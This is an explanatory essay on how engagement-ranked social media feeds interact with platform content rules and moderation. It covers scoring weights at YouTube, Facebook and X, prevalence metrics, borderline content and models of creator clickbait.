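# Engagement ranking and content rules: why platforms need moderation to correct their own feeds

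## How feeds, written rules and moderation work

Users of social and video platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube post far more material than any one person could look at. Each platform therefore uses a recommender system to choose and order what each user sees, largely by predicting what that user will watch, like or share. Each also has a moderation system, in which software and human reviewers enforce written rules about what may appear. The two systems have different purposes, so a video that the recommender ranks highly can still break the rules.

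### The feed

A *post* is any item a platform can show a user, such as a photograph, a line of text, a video or a comment. The *ranking system* is the part of the recommender that scores candidate posts for a user and orders the feed from highest score to lowest. Its *objective* is the quantity that engineers train or tune it to maximise. On YouTube, for example, this has been expected watch time, the number of minutes a viewer will probably spend on a video.

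Watch time is one form of *engagement*, the recorded actions people take on a single post, such as clicking, watching, liking, commenting or sharing. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, explains in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that platforms rely heavily on engagement because they can measure it immediately for every post in the feed. A firm may care most about advertising revenue or contented users, but nobody can trace how showing one person one post affects revenue months later.

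*Retention* is whether users keep coming back over weeks and months, and it is often measured as daily active users. Someone who watches forty videos tonight and deletes the app tomorrow has produced plenty of engagement but no retention. Tom Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that feeds ranked by engagement retain users better than unranked ones, and that company leaders would generally give up a lot of engagement for a little more retention. Engagement is therefore a proxy for what the firm wants, though usually an adequate one.

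### The rules

*The rules* are a platform's published community guidelines or standards, such as TikTok's ban on dangerous stunts. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, reproduces its guidelines in full. Under them, what happens to a video of an amateur riding a skateboard off a garage roof depends on the injury. If the jump visibly causes or is about to cause broken bones or concussion, TikTok removes the video. If it threatens only bruises or small cuts, the video stays up for adults, but TikTok keeps it out of the For You feed, the app's main stream of recommendations. A video of a professional doing a similar stunt may appear in that feed with a warning label.

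The broken-bones version is a *violating post*, which breaks the platform's rules, whether or not it is illegal. The bruises version is a *borderline post*, which comes close to breaking the rules but is allowed. *Removal* means taking a post off the platform, as TikTok does with the broken-bones version. *Demotion* means leaving a post up but lowering its score or excluding it from recommendations. People can still find the bruises version through search or on the skateboarder's page.

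### One video from upload to feed

Before the skateboard video goes up, TikTok's software examines its images, sound, title, description and keywords. It does this partly with *classifiers*, models that estimate how likely a post is to break a given rule. A classifier might estimate a 60% chance that this video breaks the rule on dangerous activities. If the software finds a clear-cut violation, such as nudity, with high confidence, it removes the post automatically. It sends doubtful cases to a human moderator. If it finds no violation, the video goes up without a person watching it first.

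TikTok (2025) reported that automation removed over 85% of the content taken down under its guidelines. YouTube, by contrast, says its software usually only flags a video and a trained reviewer decides.

If a moderator approves the skateboard video, it joins the pool of videos eligible for recommendation. TikTok says its recommender begins each feed by retrieving a large number of videos from this pool. Scoring every video for every user would take far too long, and Narayanan puts the usual shortlist at a few hundred posts. The system then estimates how likely the user is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip each candidate, and combines these estimates into a single score for that video.

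The highest-scoring videos make up the feed, after some final adjustments. If two are too similar, perhaps because they share a soundtrack, the system replaces one. Other restrictions apply at various points. For example, TikTok does not recommend anything posted by an account holder under 16. None of the predictions that TikTok lists is about how close a video comes to breaking the rules, so a skateboard jump that a moderator only just let through is ranked in the same way as a cooking video.

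Other platforms check posts at different stages. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, excludes posts already flagged as violating from the candidates for the Facebook feed. It also predicts whether each remaining post is "problematic" and uses that prediction in the post's score. The AI company xAI has published a description of X's feed, which retrieves, ranks and filters posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the published code, reports that the system selects 50 posts to show 35, because visibility checks after ranking will remove some.

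TikTok continues to check the video after it is posted. Any user can report it, and TikTok's software may send videos with many views back to moderators. So if the ranking system spreads the skateboard video widely, a moderator may review it again. If this second moderator sees a risk of serious injury, TikTok removes the video, tells the skateboarder why and puts a strike on the account. Each strike expires after 90 days, but enough of them can lead to a permanent ban. The skateboarder can appeal, and a moderator then decides whether to restore the video. Creators can also appeal when TikTok leaves a video up but keeps it out of the For You feed, though they have to switch on the app's analytics menu and look there for the reason.

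### Why firms count views

TikTok may remove the skateboard video after a million people have watched it or before anyone has. Prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating posts, reflects that difference. If 20 of every 10,000 views on Facebook are of posts that break the nudity rule, the prevalence of nudity is 0.2%. Meta's explainer, *Prevalence*, describes how staff sample views, label the post shown in each as violating or not, and calculate the violating share. The method assumes that harm grows in proportion to views.

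A count of violating posts would miss most of what ranking does. Imagine a platform with 1,000 posts, ten of them violating, and 100,000 views in all. If every post gets 100 views, the violating posts get 1,000, so prevalence (their share of all views) is 1%. If the ranking system gives one violating post 5,000 views and the other nine none, prevalence is 5%. If moderators remove all ten before anyone sees them, prevalence is zero. The number of violating uploads is ten in every case. Real feeds are closer to the second case, where views are uneven. Narayanan cites a finding that an account's most popular TikTok video has on average 64 times the views of its median video.

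The published figures are small. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts prevalence on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% for nudity and sexual activity and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content. YouTube's equivalent, the violative view rate, covers all its rules except spam. It fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

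Prevalence counts the violating views that remain after moderation, so these numbers don't measure what the ranking systems favour. A low figure could mean that a ranking system spreads few violating posts, or that it spreads many and moderators remove them quickly. The count also excludes borderline posts and changes when the rules change. When YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, its violative view rate rose slightly because views that had been acceptable now counted as violations.

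Prevalence also doesn't measure how much work went into keeping it low. The *moderation burden* is the number of moderation decisions needed, how quickly they must be made, the errors in them and the harm to the people who make them. If classifiers flag 100,000 stunt videos in a day, and such videos get most of their views within hours, reviewers have only hours to make 100,000 decisions. They will get some wrong, and they will see many injuries. Errors are common even at experienced firms. Meta reports that its enforcement precision, a measure of how often it wrongly acts against posts, averaged around 91% on Facebook at the end of June 2026, which implies that roughly one action in eleven was a mistake.

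### The gap

*The gap* is the difference between the feed that the objective selects and the feed that would be acceptable under the rules. Suppose a ranking system scored every upload for one user on engagement alone, with no moderation at any stage. If the top 100 posts included two violating posts and seven borderline posts of a kind the platform bars from recommendation, those nine posts would be the gap for that user. On a platform whose rules bar only violating posts, the gap would be two. Because some filtering nearly always comes first, hardly anyone sees the unmoderated feed, and outsiders have to infer the size of the gap from what firms remove, demote and miss.

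Content can break a platform's rules without breaking the law. Platforms forbid a great deal that is lawful in most countries; TikTok's guidelines, for example, ban insulting a person's weight or facial features. A platform could therefore obey every law and still have a wide gap between its feed and its rules. Content can also be illegal without breaking a platform's rules. In the second half of 2025, Meta restricted over 27 million items on Facebook and Instagram that broke local laws but not its own standards, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The number is so large partly because a few countries require Meta to restrict content automatically.

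A company can sincerely want dangerous stunts off its service and still run a ranking system that scores them highly, because the system learns from what people watch and nobody has trained it on the rule against stunts. TikTok tells users that it cannot guarantee that all content complies with its rules. Violating posts in a feed are therefore weak evidence that a firm is lying about its rules, which would mean publishing them with no intention of enforcing them. Firms' motives are not always pure, though. Cunningham argues that platforms want to remove sensitive material, such as nudity, hate speech and partisan speech, but do not want people to see them removing it, so they often act against it indirectly.

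The conflict between what users click and what they say they want can be confused with the conflict between a feed's ranking objective and the platform's rules. A person may linger on an angry video and regret it afterwards, and Narayanan argues that feeds built on such automatic reactions cater to our worst impulses. But users may also want what the objective promotes when it conflicts with the rules. Cunningham reports that platforms that asked users directly were often disappointed to find fairly positive attitudes towards content the firm considered sensitive. By contrast, people may click on misleading headlines and dislike what they find, even though many such headlines break no rule. A feed built entirely on users' stated wishes might therefore be better and still need moderators.

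### The argument in five premises

The claim that engagement ranking creates moderation work is really a chain of smaller claims, and each can fail separately.

1. **Ranking maximises engagement.** The platforms' own descriptions broadly support this, since predicted likes, shares and viewing time dominate the scores they describe. But firms also value retention, and some add survey answers or predictions of quality, so "maximises" may be too strong.

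2. **Engagement is higher near the limit of the rules.** The skateboard jump that nearly ends in hospital has to draw more viewers than the safe one. This is a claim about people's behaviour, and it could hold for stunts and nudity while failing for other subjects.

3. **Ranking therefore raises exposure to such posts.** The inference is not automatic. If viewers of extreme stunts would seek them out in any feed, ranking delivers the posts without adding to the total. What has to be shown is that the same users would see fewer of them under a different ordering.

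4. **Firms do not build the rules fully into the objective.** The word "fully" matters here, because Facebook's score already includes predictions about problematic posts. The premise is that such terms are too weak or too inaccurate to keep unwanted posts out of the feed by themselves.

5. **A second system must correct the result, at a cost that depends on the first.** Any open platform needs some moderation, because people upload spam and child abuse material however the feed is ordered. The premise therefore concerns the additional work: more decisions, or more urgent ones, than the same uploads would have required under another ranking.

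## What a ranking system is trained to maximise

Ranking involves both prediction and valuation, which the first premise, that ranking maximises engagement, treats as one task. A model predicts how likely a user is to like, share or finish each post, and people at the company decide how much each of those actions should count. Engineers train the model only to be accurate, and an accurate model could be used for almost any feed, including one that buried the posts people were most likely to share. What a platform maximises depends on how it combines the predictions.

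### The scoring formula

Most large platforms combine them in a weighted sum. Cunningham believes this is true of almost every personalised recommender, including those of Netflix and Amazon. For a user *u* and a post *i*, the score is

score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*u*, *i*) + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ(*u*, *i*)

Each *p* is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action, such as commenting, if the post appears in the feed. Each *w* is the weight the platform gives that action. Some terms use an expected amount, such as seconds of viewing, instead of a probability. An unwelcome action, such as reporting the post, can have a negative weight.

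The probabilities come from records of past behaviour. Every time an app shows someone a post, it logs what happened next, for example, that the user watched a cooking video to the end but didn't like it or comment on it. Training adjusts the model to bring its predictions for these logged cases closer to what people did. If the predictions are good, 1,000 showings that each had a 10% predicted chance of a like will produce about 100 likes.

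According to Cunningham, the best predictors of engagement are often simple measures of how much this user has engaged with similar posts and how much other users have engaged with this one. Neural networks help most when there is little history. In both cases, the prediction is based on past behaviour. If someone has stopped to watch the last 50 skateboarding accidents, the model will predict that they will stop for the next, regardless of what they would say about it if asked.

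Firms set the weights by experiment because they can't work out from logs how many likes a comment is worth. Engineers give a random group of users a feed with new weights, leave everyone else on the old ones, and compare the groups on measures such as time spent and daily active users. Someone then has to decide whether a result such as more comments but slightly less viewing is an improvement.

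The choice of weights for likes and comments can reverse the order of a feed. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.5% chance of commenting on it, while for post B the chances are 4% and 2%. If likes and comments count equally, A scores 0.10 + 0.005 = 0.105 and B scores 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, so A comes first. If a comment is worth 15 likes, A scores 0.10 + 0.075 = 0.175 and B scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so B comes first. B ranks above A whenever a comment is worth more than four likes. Both orderings maximise "engagement" for the same user and posts.

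### YouTube: from clicks to minutes to ratings

Until 2012, YouTube's recommender favoured the videos people were most likely to click. Uploaders responded with misleading and often sexualised thumbnails, as Narayanan recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, which counted an ignored video as zero minutes and a video abandoned after a minute as one. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president, wrote in a 2021 company blog post that views immediately fell by 20%. Cunningham reports that retention rose in the longer run.

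*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, describes a model that learns to distinguish showings that led to a click from those that did not, with each click weighted by the minutes watched. Suppose YouTube shows an honest video 1,000 times and 50 people click, watching for four minutes on average. The model learns odds of 200 minutes to 950 unclicked showings, or 0.21, which is close to the true average of 0.2 minutes per showing. With the same number of showings, a video with a misleading thumbnail might get 150 clicks of half a minute each. Its odds are 75 to 850, or 0.09, less than half the honest video's score despite three times as many clicks.

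Watch time is also a poor guide, because people sit through things they don't much like. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Goodrow explained that only videos rated four or five stars count towards what YouTube calls "valued watchtime". Few viewers answer, so YouTube trained another model to predict how everyone else would have responded. Goodrow says the recommender now uses clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube has not made public how heavily it weighs a predicted five-star rating against minutes watched.

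### Facebook: points for conversation

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions", chiefly between friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* later found, in documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, that the company was also motivated by worry about a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017.

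Facebook did not publish its weights. Hagey and Horwitz reported in 2021 that, according to the leaked documents, a like gave a post one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text gave it five, and a "significant" comment gave it 30. Further multipliers depended on how close the poster and the person responding were. At 30 points a comment, post B in the example above would score more than twice as much as post A. A post that started an argument could score very well because the formula counted comments whether or not the commenters enjoyed the exchange.

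Facebook revised the points repeatedly. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus traced the changes for the angry-face reaction in the *Washington Post* in 2021. Facebook cut its value from five likes to four in 2018, then cut it and the other reactions to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, Facebook cut the angry face to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. The company also made exceptions for civic and health posts.

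Facebook's current feed ranking uses more than predictions about conversation. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) reports that answers to the survey question "is this post worth your time?" help inform the ranking, and Meta's own description also includes predictions about problematic posts. The weights remain private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a low predicted survey score moves a post down one place or a hundred.

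### X: the published code

X was still the only major social network to have made parts of its recommender public when Engadget published *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* in early 2026.

The company, then called Twitter, first released code in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reports that the accompanying notes weighted a like at half a retweet, a reply at 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered at 75. These values later changed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that Twitter had already updated the file once, and the April 2023 list reproduced in *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge, 2026) gives a reply a weight of 13.5.

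X published a rebuilt ranking system in January 2026. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, its central model is based on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, and predicts a user's reactions from their past likes, replies, viewing time and blocks. Researchers complained to Engadget that the release was of little use for understanding the feed. In May, X (2026) added a version that outsiders could run. X published the production weights on 13 August, and Antipov (2026) listed the main ones in a Russian news report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

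| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. Many users missed this, divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. Rare actions need large weights to have any influence, and according to the note, the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of the probability of a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a typical post, that chance adds 0.025 to the post's score.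 The chance of a report would be under 0.005%, which subtracts less than 0.012.

The term for reports brings X's formula closer to its rules than any other term in the table, but it still depends on a prediction of whether one viewer will report the post. A post that breaks the rules but delights its audience has a low predicted chance of being reported, so this term barely reduces its score.

Each second of expected viewing time adds only 0.004 to a post's score, but the seconds add up. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that 125 seconds contribute as much as a like predicted with certainty, so a post expected to hold someone's attention for ten seconds gains as much as it would from an 8% chance of a like. X then makes several adjustments to the sum, including multiplying the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75 and progressively marking down repeated posts by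 the same author. These adjustments sacrifice some predicted engagement for variety.

The weights have already changed. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of the newest release, from after 24 November, puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72. The "not interested" penalty was −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October. Each of those two values was exactly 10% larger than the one before it, so it seems much more likely that people set them by hand than that a model learned them. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies. According to X, predicted replies no longer add to the score of a labelled post, although Mick could not confirm that the final switch is on.

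In October, Musk described new models that would better predict how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) found no explanation of when they would arrive or how much they would affect ranking.

Code in a public repository does not prove what runs on the company's servers, but researchers who studied the feed itself reached a compatible result. Their paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that X put engagement above all else when assembling the For You feed, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

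### Engagement as a means to retention

People who have worked at these companies often object that "maximises engagement" misdescribes them. Arcamona and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, write that Instagram's goal is to create value for users, not to keep them on the app for as long as possible. They note that Instagram makes some sensationalist and misleading posts ineligible for recommendation however much engagement they attract. They also argue that ranking by topic is driven by the content rather than by users' interactions with it.

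The point about ineligible posts is fair, but it describes a filter around the ranking, not the quantity used to rank posts. The argument about topics is weaker because a system has to learn that a user likes football, and according to the article itself, recommenders learn what people like from ratings or engagement.

Cunningham's version of the objection, that engagement is only a proxy for retention, has better support. In experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1–9% higher long-term daily use than people with unranked feeds, and spend at least 10% more time on the platform. Most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction, so teams often get targets for short-term engagement, which is easier to measure.

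Sorting posts by engagement will raise retention if the posts that attract more engagement also tend to bring people back. The gain will be smaller than sorting directly by retention would produce, if that were possible. The method fails for any class of posts where higher engagement goes with fewer people coming back.

Engagement ranking rewards misleading headlines because people see a headline's appeal before they click but can judge its quality only afterwards. Cunningham compares this to selling apples on looks alone, which would leave shoppers with beautiful apples that taste of nothing. In most of Facebook's experiments, demoting clickbait and similar posts increased long-run retention, even though people had been clicking on them. YouTube's move to watch time fits the same pattern. Jokes and pretty pictures are less of a problem because people can judge them immediately.

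A firm that corrects for all of this is still not optimising for compliance with its rules. Cunningham reports that sensitive posts, such as nudity and abuse, often attract engagement and also keep users coming back, in which case switching from engagement to retention would leave them near the top of the feed. The first premise therefore holds in a looser form, which is that platforms rank mostly by predicted engagement, choose the weights with retention in mind, and add corrections for quality. For the argument about moderation, the exact objective matters less than the fact that neither engagement nor retention measures compliance with the rules.

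### Users with inconsistent preferences

Retention and engagement can also diverge because people do not always do what they want to do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, models this with a user who has an impulsive, short-sighted side and a forward-looking side. The platform in the model aims only to make the user better off, but it can observe only engagement.

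In a simplified example, one person watches ten videos in an evening, each slightly better than whatever else they might have been doing. If each video has a benefit of 1, they end the evening 10 better off. Another person's videos are each slightly worse than the alternative, at −0.2, but after every video there is a 90% chance that they impulsively watch another. They also watch ten on average, so the platform's logs look the same for both people, even though the second ends the evening 2 worse off.

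Suppose engineers test an autoplay feature that raises the second person's chance of continuing to 95%. The average session doubles to 20 videos, so the experiment succeeds by the usual measures, even though the loss also doubles, to 4.

Even a platform with good motives can misjudge what users want if it infers this from their behaviour. More behavioural data would not correct the mistake, but survey answers might, because people are more likely to answer a survey with their long-term interests in mind.

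Measuring retention also gives some protection, provided that people's forward-looking side decides whether they open the app. Someone who knows that one video will turn into 20 may delete the app. But their engagement can keep rising until the day they leave, and an experiment lasting a few weeks may end before then. If people also open the app out of habit, even the number of daily active users will partly measure impulse.

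## Why posts close to breaking the rules rank high

The second premise is that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules. This matters because a ranking system that ignores the rules would still produce an acceptable feed if people engaged most with acceptable posts. The best-known source for the premise is a note on content governance that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published in November 2018.

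### Zuckerberg's engagement curve

According to the note, posts get more engagement on average as they approach the limit, "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed". Zuckerberg added that this happens even when people later tell Facebook they didn't like the post. *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* (Massachi, 2022) reproduces the accompanying chart. The horizontal axis runs from harmless posts to prohibited ones, the vertical axis shows engagement, and the curve climbs as it approaches the limit.

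According to Packt Hub's summary of the note, the pattern extended beyond news to photographs close to the limit on nudity. Those with revealing clothing or sexually suggestive poses also got more engagement on average. Massachi, an engineer who co-founded an organisation for people who have worked on safety at social media companies, finds this unsurprising, since drivers slow down to look at accidents and supermarkets put tabloids next to the checkout. Time spent staring at a post in horror adds as much to its viewing time as time spent enjoying it.

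Zuckerberg argued that a stricter rule would not help. If engagement rises steadily with suggestiveness and Facebook banned the most suggestive tenth of swimwear photographs, the most engaging ones left would be those just inside the new limit, and people who wanted an audience would post more of them. Zuckerberg called this an incentive problem and proposed showing borderline posts to fewer people.

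Facebook did not publish the data behind the curve. The chart had no numbers on either axis, and the note did not give the size of the increase, so it could have been 5% or 500%. The Verge's *Facebook will reduce reach of 'sensationalist and provocative' content* (2018) described the chart as "completely non-scientific". The note also did not explain how staff measured a post's distance from the limit or which actions they counted as engagement.

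It is hard to measure how close a post is to breaking a rule. For example, it is not obvious whether a cruel joke about someone's weight is closer than a photograph of a bruise. Massachi therefore suggests swapping the chart's axes. A platform would sort posts into bands by predicted engagement and report what percentage of each band is harmful. If harmful posts tend to get more engagement, the percentage will rise with each higher band. Platforms already have the predictions, and Massachi argues that they could all publish the result.

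### Conflicting accounts from Facebook and YouTube

A leaked Facebook memo dated 15 April 2019 supports the curve, though without much detail. The *Indian Express* obtained it, and Newslaundry's *Of borderline content ignored by Facebook, 40% was problematic* (2021) summarises it. Borderline posts got more interaction than benign ones, and ten times as many views as posts Facebook had flagged as violating.

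The useful comparison is with benign posts. The tenfold difference in views could arise even if violating posts were the most engaging, because Facebook removes many of them before they collect views, and there may be more borderline posts to begin with.

In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *The Whole YouTube Radicalizes People Story Doesn't Seem To Have Much Evidence*, YouTube said it had seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average. As an example, it said that uploaders post far more videos claiming the Earth is flat than round, but that the flat-earth videos get far fewer views each. It added that only a very small portion of surveyed viewers found borderline videos satisfying.

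Low view counts are weak evidence here, because YouTube also said it had spent heavily on keeping such videos from reaching wide audiences through recommendations. An average across all viewers is also a poor guide to how a personalised feed will rank a video, because the feed ranks videos separately for each viewer. If 1% of viewers will watch a flat-earth video to the end and everyone else will skip it, its average will be very low, but a ranking system that can identify that 1% will still rank it high for them.

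The two companies may also have had different posts in mind. Zuckerberg's example was near-nudity and YouTube's was a false claim, and there is no reason to expect people to respond to both in the same way. Another result from YouTube points to a difference between kinds of post. People clicked on "salacious or tabloid-type" videos, but when YouTube demoted them, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

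### Posts that disappoint and posts that offend

Low-quality posts, such as misleading headlines, and sensitive posts, such as abuse, both attract engagement but affect retention differently. An appendix to Cunningham's essay describes this with a covariance model of five attributes that each post has for a given user: predicted engagement, effect on the user's retention, quality by some objective test, sensitivity, and what the user would say about the post in a survey. In the model, each pair of attributes tends to rise together (+), tends to move in opposite directions (−), or has no consistent relationship (0).

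| | Engagement | Quality | Sensitivity | Survey preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retention** | + | + | 0 | + |
| **Engagement** | | − | + | + |
| **Quality** | | | 0 | 0 |
| **Sensitivity** | | | | + |

Cunningham inferred the signs of these correlations from experiments and leaked documents, and he gives no sizes. Engagement and quality can both correlate positively with retention even though they correlate negatively with each other. Similarly, tall people tend to be heavier and fit people tend to be lighter, but both might do well at basketball.

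The model also gives a formula for the retention to expect from a post. Measure every attribute in standard deviations from its average. Let *a* be the correlation of engagement with retention, *b* the correlation of quality with retention, and *c* the correlation of engagement with quality. For a post with engagement *e* and quality *q*,

expected retention = [(*a* − *bc*)*e* + (*b* − *ac*)*q*] / (1 − *c*²)

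With invented values of *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.2 and *c* = −0.2, whose signs match the table, the formula becomes (0.34*e* + 0.26*q*) / 0.96. A misleading headline with engagement of 2 and quality of −2 has an expected retention of 0.17. A solid article with engagement of 1 and quality of 1 has an expected retention of 0.63. The headline therefore ranks above the article by engagement but below it by retention.

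The result is different for sensitive posts. Here sensitivity, *s*, replaces quality, with *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.2, again following the table. Expected retention is (0.30*e* − 0.06*s*) / 0.96. An abusive post with engagement of 2 and sensitivity of 2 has an expected retention of 0.50, against 0.31 for an inoffensive post with engagement of 1 and average sensitivity. The abusive post therefore ranks first by both engagement and expected retention.

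The zero in the table may be too low. Cunningham reports that demoting sensitive posts often reduced retention, and infers that sensitivity and retention are positively correlated. That correlation would widen the abusive post's lead. There is little outside evidence, but Cunningham cites a 2023 study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who estimated that filtering out the most toxic 7% of what people saw on Facebook cut the amount they consumed by 20%. Cunningham finds this result odd because consumption fell by more than twice the amount filtered out.

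A firm that pursues retention therefore has little commercial reason to correct for sensitive posts, and many written rules concern posts of this kind.

### How a weak correlation fills the top of a feed

Even a small effect of sensitivity on engagement can have a large effect on the feed, because the feed contains only the highest-scoring posts. Cunningham's model assumes that the attributes are jointly normal, which is enough to calculate the effect. Joint normality means that each attribute follows a bell curve and that any two have a straight-line relationship.

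Suppose a platform has a million posts, and the correlation between their engagement and sensitivity is 0.2. This is a weak correlation, since differences in sensitivity account for only 4% of the variation in engagement. The most sensitive 1% of posts, or 10,000, break the rules. The platform does no moderation and shows the most engaging 1%, also 10,000 posts.

If the two attributes were unrelated, 100 of the 10,000 posts shown would be violating, the same 1% as in the pool. With a correlation of 0.2, about 340 would be, or 3.4%. The average violating post is only about half a standard deviation more engaging than the average post. But a post needs to be 2.33 standard deviations above average to make the feed, and a small shift in a bell curve greatly increases the share of posts above a cutoff that high.

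| Correlation between engagement and sensitivity | Violating share of posts shown |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 3.4% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 12.9% |

The more selective a platform is, the larger the share of violating posts in its feed. At a correlation of 0.2, violating posts make up 2.2% of the feed if the platform shows the top 10% of the pool, and 4.6% if it shows the top 0.1%. A large platform picks a few hundred posts for each user from a pool of many millions, which is well under 0.1%.

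Ranking also raises the share of borderline posts. If the next most sensitive 4% of the pool counts as borderline, those posts fill about 9.5% of the feed when the platform shows the top 1%. Together, borderline and violating posts make up nearly 13% of what people see, but only 5% of uploads. Removing every violating post would leave most of that 13% in place.

The figure of 0.2 is an assumption, and nobody outside the companies knows the true value for any platform. The straight-line relationship is also a simplification. Zuckerberg's curve describes posts that Facebook allows, but this calculation extends the trend to posts well beyond the limit. If most people recoil from real gore, engagement might fall at the extreme. The violating share would then be lower than in the table, while the borderline share would change less.

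### Measuring posts that people have already seen

A company can measure engagement only with posts it has shown to someone. Zuckerberg's curve could therefore result from the platform's own filtering, which can create such a pattern among the posts shown even when none exists among all posts.

Suppose a pool contains 500 harmless posts and 500 borderline ones, and each group has 50 very engaging posts, 200 moderately engaging ones and 250 dull ones. The platform shows harmless posts that are at least moderately engaging, but it demotes borderline posts, so it shows only the very engaging ones. People see 250 harmless posts, 20% of which are very engaging, and 50 borderline posts, all of which are very engaging. An analyst working from the logs would conclude that borderline posts are five times as likely to be very engaging, even though the two groups in the pool are equally engaging.

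Cunningham raises this objection about a leaked 2019 Facebook analysis, which found that low-quality posts had significantly higher predicted engagement. It is unclear from the document whether the analyst studied all available posts or only those that people saw. The same doubt applies to Zuckerberg's curve and the memo on borderline posts, because Facebook was already demoting some kinds of posts when staff took those measurements.

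Selection can also hide a real correlation. When a platform selects purely on engagement, all the posts it shows are highly engaging, so sensitivity has little variation in engagement left to explain. In the million-post example, the correlation falls from 0.2 in the pool to about 0.06 among the posts shown. Company logs could therefore overstate or understate the effect, depending on how heavily the platform was already penalising sensitive posts. Showing a small random sample of the whole pool would give a less biased estimate, but would give some users a duller and possibly nastier feed.

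### What users say about such posts

Zuckerberg's claim that people dislike these posts afterwards is also questionable. In Cunningham's experience, answers to most survey questions about individual posts correlate strongly with engagement and often negatively with objective quality. People often rate misinformation as "informative" or "worth my time". The table above has a plus sign between sensitivity and survey preference for similar reasons.

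Users' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and platforms do not choose the wording neutrally. Cunningham describes firms testing several versions and comparing the answers with their internal measures of quality and sensitivity, which is how awkward questions such as "is this good for the world?" come into use. If a firm keeps the version on which borderline posts score badly, it will find that its users disapprove of borderline posts.

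This doesn't weaken the claim that such posts attract engagement, and if people like them as well as click on them, the case for the second premise is stronger. Whether people like the posts does affect which remedies are likely to work. Adding survey answers to the score will push down posts that people regret opening, but it may do nothing about a hateful post whose audience is glad to have seen it.

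### How creators respond

The pool of posts, treated as fixed so far, changes as people who want an audience learn what ranks high and make more of it. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a competition. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much to use "gaming tricks", such as sensational language. Both raise engagement. Tricks take less effort than quality but make the post less pleasant, and users ignore any post that leaves them worse off than doing something else. The platform recommends the most engaging post that the user is willing to consume, and that post's creator wins a prize worth 1.

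In a simple version of the model, engagement is quality plus tricks. A unit of quality costs 1 and a unit of tricks costs 0.1. Suppose users will put up with two units of tricks for every unit of quality. A creator who offers 0.3 units of quality and no tricks scores 0.3 on engagement. Adding 0.6 units of tricks, the most users will accept at that quality, triples the score to 0.9 but raises the cost only from 0.3 to 0.36. A rival using quality alone would have to spend more than 0.9, nearly the whole prize, to beat that score.

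The rival's cheaper option is to raise quality to 0.4, at which users tolerate 0.8 units of tricks. The post then scores 1.2 at a cost of 0.48. Quality and tricks therefore rise together. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, when tricks cost something and all users are equally tolerant of them, a post with more tricks has at least as much quality. The model therefore predicts well-made posts with as much provocation as the audience will tolerate.

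Making tricks harder can lower quality. A creator who has to use tricks to compete, and puts in effort worth the entire prize, can produce 0.83 units of quality when the effort tricks require is set at 0.1, but only 0.5 units when it is set at 0.5. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the ranking formula might improve quality, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game it.

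Engagement ranking can even leave users worse off than random recommendations would. Suppose a post made with no effort is still mildly pleasant. Creators gain nothing from tricks when recommendations are random, so users keep that pleasure. Engagement ranking rewards tricks, so creators add them until much or all of the pleasure is gone.

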